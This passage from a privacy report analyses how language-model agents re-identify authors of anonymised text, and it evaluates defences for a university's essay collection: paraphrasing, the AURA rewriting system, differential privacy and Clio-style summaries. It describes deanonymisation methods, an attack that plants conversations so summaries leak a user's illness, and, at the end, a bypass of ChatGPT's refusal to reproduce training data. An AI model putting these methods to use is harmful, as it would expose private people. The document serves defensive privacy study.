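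The agent did well when it only had to decide whether one known journalist had written an article. With 500 earlier articles by that journalist, it reached an F1 score of 0.827 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). With only 10 earlier articles, the score was 0.674. When the agent had to tell ten journalists apart, the score fell to 0.363, even with the full set of features. In an open search, where the agent had to find the candidates itself, its first choice was right for 7.8% of articles when it had a prepared database of authors. It identified nobody without the database.

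The agent can also list the features that identified an author and use them to guide a rewrite. This cut the F1 score for one known journalist from 0.827 to 0.561, compared with 0.762 after an ordinary paraphrase. In the open search, the share of articles with the true author among the top three fell from 15.6% to 1.2%. The results are promising for texts whose wording can change, but they come from English news articles, where editors have already removed some of the writers' habits.

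### Facts that point to a person: the AOL search logs

Content can identify a writer even if their style is unremarkable. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published a research dataset of some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. Within days, *New York Times* reporters had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers, including those about her friends' illnesses.

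The reporters needed patience and some luck. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated their exercise with an AI agent that could search the web. The researchers removed search histories in which users had looked up their own names, then chose 40 with recurring references to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The agent named a specific person for 10 of them, and the researchers could support each answer with public evidence. Typically the agent combined a profession, a local institution and a few habits until the public records fitted only one person.

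Ko and colleagues chose promising search histories, so their result of ten out of 40 is not a rate for search users in general. In another test, they gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked, and it identified one person, a member of a group of at most 12 users. They acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often people are identifiable in practice.

### Matching thousands of accounts

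To measure how often linkage succeeds, researchers need a large test with known answers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built several such tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. One used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match each profile to its owner's account among about 89,000.

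A language model first summarised what each account revealed about its owner. The program converted the summaries into embeddings and found the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. Language models then chose the best candidate, checked it and gave a confidence score. The program named nobody if the score was below a set threshold. As with name detectors, a stricter threshold increases precision but lowers recall, which here is the share of people the program finds.

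Two other tests split each Reddit user's activity into two artificial accounts. One separated their posts in a general film forum from those in smaller film forums, and the other separated older comments from newer ones, with a year's gap between them.

| What the program had to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
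| Posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Older and newer Reddit comments | 10,000 | | about 33% |

On the LinkedIn task, an older method based on lists of employers, cities and skills reached a recall of only 0.1% at 99% precision. On the film forums, the program used only which films people had discussed, when, and how much they had liked them. At 90% precision, it found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Each extra detail, even an opinion about a film, can make a person easier to find.

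These figures probably overstate the risk for careful people. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would. The language models may also have been trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts. Lermen and colleagues point out that results improved when the models reasoned for longer, so memory alone cannot explain them. They also note that an attacker would benefit from such memory just as much.

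### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available language models and web search to try to identify the scientists. A model picked out 24 interviews that seemed to mention a published work, and an agent searched for matching publications. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six.

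Some of the six were theses, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some interviewees had reason to worry about being identified, because they had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills.

Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Under the GDPR, consent can be a legal basis for publishing a transcript, but it does not make the transcript anonymous.

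The success rate depends on the group used for the calculation. The six identifications are 25% of the interviews that mentioned a publication but about 5% of all the scientists. Lermen and colleagues later attempted 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had correctly named nine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so all these counts rest on the judgement of the researchers, who may have missed people.

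Wen and Li therefore created 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. They removed the direct identifiers and blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found these people. The best agents identified 47–48% of the people. Three models identified 15–28% without web search, from what they had learned in training. Even after names and other named entities were masked in a sample of interviews that the agents had solved, at least one agent still identified the person in 85% of them.

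The difference between 3.4% and 48% is largely due to who was tested. Everyone in the artificial set had a web page about their work, while many of the real interviewees may have left nothing online that matched what they told the interviewer.

### Inferring traits that narrow the field

Attribute inference means deducing facts about a writer that the text does not state. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post whose writer complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout" and crowds at the mall before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer also recalls coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. A reader can infer that the writer probably lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old.

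In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues used language models to infer traits such as location, income and occupation from 520 real Reddit profiles. The first guess of the best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time. Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that divides the work among four AI agents, reached 85–92% accuracy.

Scores like these depend on how precise the answer has to be. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), several models inferred people's occupations from 50 tweets per person. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well with broad categories but worse with finer ones, and Gemini did best at both levels. Scores also depend on whether the model may decline to answer. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference, and not to guess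 from stereotypes. Evidence on newer models is still limited. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that only 5.8% of the published work they reviewed dealt with this kind of inference.

A few traits can quickly narrow the list of possible authors. Suppose 10% of the university's 3,000 students come from one county, a quarter of those are in their final year and 4% of those study music. If the traits are independent, three students remain. But if each inference is right 85% of the time, all three are right only about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the group leaves out the true author in roughly four cases out of ten. Inference works best for narrowing the search, with other evidence to confirm the result.

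### How often is a match right?

Suppose a program compares a nameless text with the writing of each of 10,000 people, one of whom wrote it. It recognises the true author 90% of the time and wrongly reports a match for one in every 1,000 other people. On average it reports 0.9 true matches and about 10 false ones, so a match is right only about 8% of the time (0.9 ÷ 10.9). If the false match rate is one in 100,000 instead, the program reports about 0.1 false matches, and a match is right about 90% of the time (0.9 ÷ 1.0).

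The program is "90% accurate" at recognising the author in both cases. We can learn little about how it would perform in a large population from a study that reports only this figure, or that tests equal numbers of texts by the suspect and by others. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at 90% and 99% precision.

Their main tests still assume that the person is somewhere among the candidates, which an attacker often can't know. They give a formula for the general case:

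precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Let π be the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates. In those searches, the program names the right person with probability T and someone else with probability M. In the other searches, it names somebody with probability F. Suppose T is 50% and both M and F are 1%. If π is 100%, 98% of the names the program gives are right. If π is 1%, only 33% are right.

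When few searches have a right answer, a program can limit false matches by answering only when it is very confident. In the Reddit test with older and newer comments, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, their method would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of its answers correct.

An author can still be identified when a program's precision is low. A program might narrow 10,000 candidates to 11, including the true author. If the text also mentions a ferry and an island school, a quick search may be enough to rule out the other ten.

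### One text and no list of suspects

Until recently, an attacker needed either signed texts to compare or facts to search for. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an easier method in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. She gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it, and the model named her. It also identified her from a university application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though the essay's mention of competitive debating may have helped. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, but sometimes named other people from the same social circle.

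In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, the blogger justismills objects that Piper is well known in a particular niche and epitomises its style. One of Piper's readers suspected that the model guessed her because she often plays this game with AI models. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but the book may have been in the model's training data.

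A much larger test has since answered some of these doubts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, used 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which had never published the reviews or disclosed who wrote them. Only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, had access to the reviews. Given a single review, with no web search or list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person out of 3,342 reviewers 55% of the time.

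The model can't have memorised who wrote these reviews, but it had probably been trained on much of the reviewers' other writing, and the method depends on that. When asked to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3, it correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people who had been inactive there. For fiction, it correctly attributed 4% of the stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads.

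The study also shows how other limits affect the results:

- Length: Fable 5.2 identified 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.
- Candidate lists: on a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the model received the conference's public list of reviewers.
- AI-written text: on public peer reviews that a detector attributed to AI, the models tested named the author only 1–4% of the time.
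- Topic: Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of 34 research papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

The last comparison suggests that much apparent recognition of style is knowledge of who works on which topics. The full text adds 23 percentage points, but it also contains more facts, so not all of that increase comes from style. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, reduced the influence of topic by choosing candidates from the same specialism. Language models picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. Gloire and Mitra criticise earlier studies for relying on obvious clues in the text and for using test papers that the models might have seen in training.

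A model's own explanation doesn't show whether it used style or topic to identify an author. Piper found some of the explanations she received absurd. Desai and colleagues found that the claims in these explanations were mostly true, but a true statement about an author may not be why the model named them.

The method is useful to an attacker because the model's stated confidence often indicates which answers are correct, so the attacker can discard the others. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct.

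### What this means for the 3,000 essays

The university is best placed to identify its students by style, because it has a complete list of candidates and may have other signed work by each of them. If it deleted the list that links codes to students but kept their signed coursework from other modules, it could probably still match many of the essays to the students who wrote them. Exams and class exercises would be particularly useful, because every student writes on the same subject and differences in topic don't interfere. Deleting the list of codes is therefore not enough to make the essays anonymous for the university.

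An outside institute is less able to identify the writer, because without signed texts it has nothing to compare the essay with. Style alone is also unlikely to let a language model identify a 20-year-old who has published almost nothing. The evidence suggests a low risk of identification for a conventional essay on bridge design by such a student. The risk is higher for a student who has written hundreds of forum posts or a weekly newspaper column.

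Anna's essay is identifiable mainly by its content. An agent with web access could combine what she says about the island and the helicopter without comparing style. If local news reported the rescue, the essay is likely to fail the EDPB's No Linkage and No Inference criteria. About €1 per essay is a realistic price for such a search, since Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile and Li paid less than $0.50 per interview.

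The risk can also grow after publication. Some of the students will become academics, journalists or politicians and publish a great deal under their own names, and later models will train on that writing. A model may then recognise work they wrote before they were known, as Piper's application essay shows. The university can't tell in 2026 which students this will apply to.

The lecturers may be easier to identify than the students. Many have published for decades, and a page of comments on an essay resembles a peer review, which Fable 5.2 was very good at attributing. Short margin notes are safer. In a smaller set of private reviews, the model identified the writer of 68% of the full reviews but 31% of the much shorter summaries by senior reviewers. If the university publishes the comments with the essays, removing the lecturer's name may not hide who gave a harsh mark.

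None of these experiments measured how often anyone can identify who wrote an ordinary student essay, so the university would have to test its own essays. It could ask a team to try to identify the writers of 200 randomly chosen essays, using the tools and information that a likely recipient would have. Even if the team identified nobody, the true share of essays whose writers can be identified could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 45 of the 3,000 essays.

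## Rewriting, noise and synthetic text as protection

Masking names leaves a writer's style and story in place. To protect the 3,000 essays further, the university could change their wording, add controlled randomness, publish artificial texts based on the real ones, or publish only summaries of the whole collection. Each method makes the writers harder to identify but removes something a researcher might want.

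### Paraphrasing by a language model

The simplest method is to ask a language model to paraphrase each essay. The model replaces Anna's vocabulary, sentence lengths and punctuation with its own, which leaves a program less to compare with her known writing habits. The story about her brother stays, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a more targeted version on 15,070 posts by ten bloggers and 3,959 Google reviews by nine frequent reviewers in Illinois. A small language model described each author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five of their texts, then rewrote the author's texts with instructions to suppress those habits and keep the content. To measure the protection, the researchers trained a classifier on the original texts and used it to predict who wrote the rewritten ones.

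They report the results as F1 scores, calculated from precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose Anna wrote 80 posts, and the classifier attributes 50 posts to her, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. A classifier that attributed every post to Anna would have perfect recall but poor precision, and therefore a low F1. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

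| Text | F1, ten bloggers | F1, nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 77 |
| Plain paraphrase | 37 | 29 |
| Paraphrase in a neutral style | 24 | 23 |
| Paraphrase guided by a description of the author's style | 26 | 21 |

The guided version cut the score by 61% for the bloggers and 73% for the reviewers. Asking only for a neutral style worked about as well, so the description of each author added little protection.

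A reduction of this size can still leave some writers identifiable. If an F1 of 0.26 is an average over ten bloggers, all ten could score 0.26, or two could score 0.9 and the other eight 0.1. In the second case, the rewriting would have almost completely failed to protect those two. The EDPB's test for anonymity applies to every person in a dataset, so the university would need to check the results for each student.

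An attacker can also adapt by retraining the classifier on rewritten reviews, which raised its score from 21 to 35 when the researchers tried it. Khan and colleagues add that a low F1 score doesn't show whether rewriting hid the style or lost the content, since a classifier also fails when half the post is missing. In one example, a blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns", which hides the blogger's style but also changes the point.

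### Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker

Anna's essay is recognisable mainly by its facts, which a paraphrase keeps. *GRASP* (2026) describes a stronger method, in which an adversary model infers private facts about the writer from the text and an anonymiser model edits the text to remove the clues. The adversary then tries again. If it can identify Anna's island from the ferry and the only school, the anonymiser might write "transport" and "my school" instead. If the adversary can still identify the island from the uncle's pub, the anonymiser removes the pub in the next round.

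Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a system called AURA around this loop. They tested it on 53 of the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts, all of which an AI agent had already traced to one person or a small group. AURA works in three stages:

1. A model with web search lists details that could identify this particular interviewee, in addition to eight standard ones such as age, occupation and place of birth.
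2. The loop rewrites the transcript until the adversary can no longer infer those details, or until it reaches a set number of rounds. The program compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed.
3. The program goes back to the original, blanks out only those passages and generates several sets of replacements. It chooses mainly by how little each set reveals, and uses the loss of content to break ties.

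Agents based on three models then searched the web for the interviewees. An attack succeeded if any name the agent returned was right. To measure how much information was lost, the researchers paired facts about the interviewees with points they had made, for example that a chemist distrusts AI-written code. They then checked how many of 4,758 such pairs another language model, standing in for a reader, could still recover.

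| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier adversarial loop | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, eight standard details only | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each person | 0–7 | 72–76% |

A short request protected people much more than detailed instructions on what to change and what to preserve, probably because the model preserved too much when given the detailed instructions. AURA's extra protection comes mostly from its first stage. A rare laboratory instrument is not on any standard list of personal details, but it may lead a search engine to the interviewee.

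Seven out of 53 is still 13%, although the rate would presumably be lower for transcripts that weren't selected for being identifiable. The bigger problem is that attackers improve. None of the three attacking models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Li and colleagues don't claim that AURA protects against future models.

### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

Neither kind of rewriting comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy provides one, in the form of a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's output. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. Let M be a program that uses randomness, x a dataset, and x′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs E,

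Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding it. If δ is 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with Anna's essay in the collection as without it, or the other way round.

Noise could protect the count of essays in Anna's seminar that mention epilepsy, which is 1 with her essay and 0 without it. Before the university publishes the count, a program adds a random whole number, positive or negative, whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. At ε = 1, the published count is 1 about 46% of the time if the collection includes Anna's essay (the program adds 0) and about 17% of the time if it doesn't (the program adds 1), a ratio of about 2.7, or e^1. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 400.

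The next table shows what ε means for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Anna's essay is in the collection.

| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Attacker's estimate could rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 96% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve far less, but at ε = 10 the guarantee by itself rules out very little.

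Noise is harder to add to prose than to a count. One approach replaces each word with a randomly chosen word of similar meaning, so "ferry" might become "boat" or, less often, "train". Another has a language model paraphrase the text and controls how randomly it picks each token. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) tests word replacement with ε between 0.5 and 3 per word, and paraphrasing with ε between about 1.1 and 1.6 per token. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) criticises word-by-word replacement for treating every word as sensitive, so it can garble a harmless word like "however" as easily as a sensitive one like "epilepsy".

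### Protecting a word, an essay or an author

An ε of 1 per word protects only individual words. It limits what a reader can learn about whether Anna wrote "ferry" or "bus" at one point in her essay, but hundreds of other words still show what the essay is about. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) explains that these amounts add up, so rewriting n tokens uses a total of nε. For an essay of 1,000 tokens at ε = 1 per token, the total is 1,000. The corresponding factor, e^1000, has 435 digits, which is too large to give the essay as a whole any meaningful protection.

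A strict guarantee for a whole essay has the opposite problem. If the program rewrites essays one at a time, the guarantee has to hold between Anna's essay and any other essay that could have been in its place. At ε = 1, every output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely for her essay as for one on bridge design. A paraphrase that reliably kept the subject would break that limit, so no program can offer both this strict guarantee and a faithful rewrite.

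Protecting an author is harder still. If a student wrote 12 of the essays, a guarantee of ε = 1 per essay allows a total ε of 12 for the student, or a factor of about 163,000. To protect the student properly, the program would have to treat all 12 essays as one record. Even that would not fully protect Anna's brother if a cousin had also written about him.

The experiments match this reasoning. Li and colleagues also tried randomised word replacement on the 53 interviews. At ε = 10 per token, the agents identified nobody, but none of the research content survived. At ε = 140, they identified between 4 and 10 people and 59% of the content survived, so AURA did better on both measures. Khan and colleagues found that randomised paraphrasing at ε = 25 cut the bloggers' F1 from 66 to 7, but raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to a language model, from 41 to 8,770.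 At ε = 100, the F1 was 58, so paraphrasing gave little protection.

Readable text thus tends to need values of ε at which the formal guarantee means almost nothing. Only testing can show what protection remains, as with an ordinary paraphrase. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that differential privacy makes re-identification impossible. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help buyers assess such promises. The university should ask any such vendor what the total ε is and whether it covers a word, an essay or a student.

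### Synthetic text made from real text

*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) presents a way to replace real posts with synthetic ones for people who publish many texts under one pseudonym. Small writing habits that reveal little in one post can identify the writer across 16 posts.

Their program condenses each post into a vaguer version, and a language model writes four new posts from it. The program discards the two that are closest in style to the original. To choose between the other two, it splits the writer's posts into two groups and prefers the candidate that makes the groups less like each other and more like other people's posts.

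The researchers tested this on 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship. An attacking program took one bundle from a user and ranked all 250 users by how well their other bundles matched it. The table shows how often the program ranked the right user in its top eight, which random guessing would do 3.2% of the time.

| Posts per bundle | Original posts | KiP, an earlier rewriting method | Synthetic posts |
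|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% | 12% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% | 32% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 61% |

The synthetic posts gave nearly complete protection against this attack when each bundle contained one post, but much less when it contained 16. The university should therefore avoid publishing all of a student's essays under one code, even after rewriting them.

Ma and colleagues say that their method does not anonymise text completely, because topics and events can remain. The method can add noise at one step, but they don't claim differential privacy for the finished posts. They also warn that making writers resemble the people around them could lead an attacker to the wrong person. A student who has never been depressed might then be suspected of writing an essay about depression.

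### When the style is the subject of study

Suppose a linguist wants to study how students writing in a second language use "the" and "a". One student wrote, "I go to the home when my brother have seizure." A paraphrase might read, "I went home when my brother had a seizure." This keeps the facts but removes the errors the linguist wanted to count. Rewriting that hides the student's style more thoroughly would leave even less for this study to analyse.

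Using more essays would not solve the problem. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) found that differentially private rewriting changes style systematically, as well as disturbing individual words. Random errors tend to cancel out over 3,000 essays, but if the program usually restores missing articles, the average will still be wrong. A table of error counts, or access to the originals on the university's own system, would serve the linguist better. A researcher who only wants to know which subjects students choose could use the rewritten essays.

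Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, measured the loss of personal voice. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reword tweets for 250 Twitter users in the style of each user's earlier tweets. Two other models then judged whether Claude's version or a human-written one suited the user better, and chose Claude's 49.7% of the time. The researchers repeated the test after Claude had rewritten the earlier tweets as neutral profiles, without slang, personal details or cultural references. The judges then chose Claude's version only 13.0% of the time, even though they found that 94.8% of the neutral profiles had kept their meaning.

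The 13.0% is the average of two very different judges' figures, 22.4% and 3.6%, but both judges clearly detected the loss. The rewriting also removed style much more effectively than facts. Informal language disappeared from all the profiles, but 48.4% still contained details of the user's personal life, down from 81.6%. Rewriting Anna's essay could likewise remove her style but still leave the description of her brother's illness.

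### Publishing only summaries: Clio

Some research needs no individual texts at all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude:

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. The program converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones.
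3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private information.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.

An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries, but three of the five steps rely on a model following its instructions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to descriptions this detailed.

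Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR each study about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The teams saw only summaries and counts. This protects users but makes errors hard to catch, because nobody can compare a category with the conversations in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected a badly worded prompt had made them misleading.

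### An attack on the summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an outsider could make such summaries reveal a user's illness. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chatbot conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make the illness appear in a published summary.

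When the attacker knew one symptom, the attack recovered the illness with near certainty in 17–65% of cases, depending on which language models ran the system. Claude models gave the best protection. With those models and five known symptoms, the attack succeeded in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The researchers ran these tests without Clio's final check, but they tested such checks separately and found that the checks missed major leaks.

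Before the 2026 release, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the summaries. The team identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes. The company considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the research question or sampling period in advance, and the planted text would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn of a study's design beforehand.

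Sampling is Anthropic's best defence. If a study includes one conversation in 100, the target's conversation has a 1% chance of being included, however many others the attacker plants. Secrecy about timing is a weaker defence because the partnerships began in February 2026 and the conversations date from April and May, so a partner could in principle have known about a study before those conversations took place.

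### Summaries with differential privacy

Urania, a system from Google, produces similar summaries with a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the group sizes and skips groups that appear too small. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. It then writes each summary using only the most frequent keywords. The guarantee for each conversation holds no matter what other conversations an attacker plants.

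Differential privacy greatly reduces how much the summaries cover. At its weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics found in summaries made without differential privacy, and at its strictest only 8%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5 across all the steps. Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee covers each conversation rather than each user, so a person who discussed the same illness 20 times has much weaker protection.

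The same amount of noise does more damage to a small collection, so the university could probably publish only a few broad topics from its 3,000 essays. Epilepsy would not be one of them if only Anna wrote about it. That protects her family, but it makes the summaries useless for research on how students write about rare experiences.

### Rewriting is itself processing

To rewrite Anna's essay, a language model has to process the original, including the passage on her brother's illness. The university therefore needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for the rewriting, even if its only aim is to protect her. If it uses an outside provider's model, it also sends the original essay to that provider.

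The university could avoid this by running a model on its own machines. Khan and colleagues used one with only about 3 billion parameters, and AURA worked about as well with freely downloadable models as with GPT-4.1. But Li and colleagues ran AURA's downloadable models through a hosting service and used another model with web search to choose the identifying details. If the university copied the search step, it might send clues about Anna to a search engine.

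These methods also create new personal data. Khan and colleagues' method produces a description of each author's writing habits, which could help someone recognise the author elsewhere. AURA produces a list that matches each replaced passage to the original words. If the university keeps that list, it can use it to restore Anna's original essay, so the rewritten version remains personal data for the university.

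## Personal data inside trained language models

Language models memorise some passages of their training text, and people can sometimes recover those passages. Even if the university kept all 3,000 essays on its own machines and shared only the finished feedback tool, someone might still be able to get students' writing out of the model.

### How a model retains a passage

A trained model consists of numbers adjusted during training, with no file that holds Anna's essay. The chance that the model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token in a 20-token sentence about her brother's seizures a probability of 20%, it will produce the sentence word for word about once in 100 trillion attempts (0.2^20). If training raises each probability to 95%, the chance is about 36% (0.95^20). The sentence is then effectively in the model,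 spread across numbers that also help to predict other text.

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted biographies, court cases, chat logs and other texts into the corpus up to 256 times each. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. The final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but texts from the last quarter were easier to recover than texts spread throughout.

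Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Dilution is hard to reconcile with data minimisation if the added text is also about people. The university's tool would do the opposite of both recommendations, because fine-tuning comes last and uses a small collection, often several times over. But the evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently increased the number of personal details researchers could extract from smaller models, but not from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The larger models revealed more even before fine-tuning. Frequency alone does not predict what a model retains, because in the same study models memorised details in frequently repeated document headers only when the researchers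 raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about tenfold.

Unusual text is exposed for a different reason. A model can learn to complete "Dublin is the capital of" from thousands of sentences, but it can predict "my uncle's pub is on the way to the island's only school" well only by retaining something specific to that sentence. Once a prompt contains the unusual opening, few other continuations are as likely as the original. An unusual sentence that appears once in a huge corpus usually cannot be recovered from the model, but one that recurs in copies of the same blog post is at much greater risk.

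### Memorisation, guessing and looking things up

A chatbot that gives someone's correct email address may have guessed it rather than memorised it. If the prompt includes Ciara Nolan's name, her employer and the firstname.lastname pattern the firm uses for its addresses, the model can work out hers without having seen it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how often this explains apparent leaks. Working in 32 languages, they gave models the text that preceded real email addresses and phone numbers in the training corpus. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. By the researchers' measure, the prompt already contained about 90% of the email address when the model succeeded, compared with 50% when it failed. Many of the correct phone numbers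 followed a nearly identical fax number or extension. When the researchers excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

These are good reasons to distrust older leak counts, but the models were small by current standards. The method also excludes some details that a model may have memorised but could also have guessed. A correct guess at Ciara Nolan's address still gives the user information about her, so the GDPR can apply to the output even if the model never stored the address.

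Comparing a model's completions of its training text with its completions of text it has never seen can separate memorisation from guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 32 billion parameters the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. It completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long exact match much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

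Membership inference tests only whether a given text was in the training data. The result can itself be sensitive, for example if the training data was a collection of failed essays. The eight methods that Luo and colleagues tried on passages containing email addresses did little better than chance. In the *Hubble* models, membership was easier to detect when the training data contained more copies of the text.

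Many chatbots search the web or a database and add what they find to the prompt. If the feedback tool looks up Anna's earlier essays in the university's files and quotes a sentence from one, the sentence comes from those files, and deleting it there stops the tool from retrieving it. An investigator can often tell whether a sentence comes from the search or from the model itself by switching off the search and asking again.

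### Extraction from GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, then used signs of unusual model confidence to select passages that probably came from its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some rare and sensitive. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models. They also bypassed the training that normally kept ChatGPT from reproducing such text, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025).

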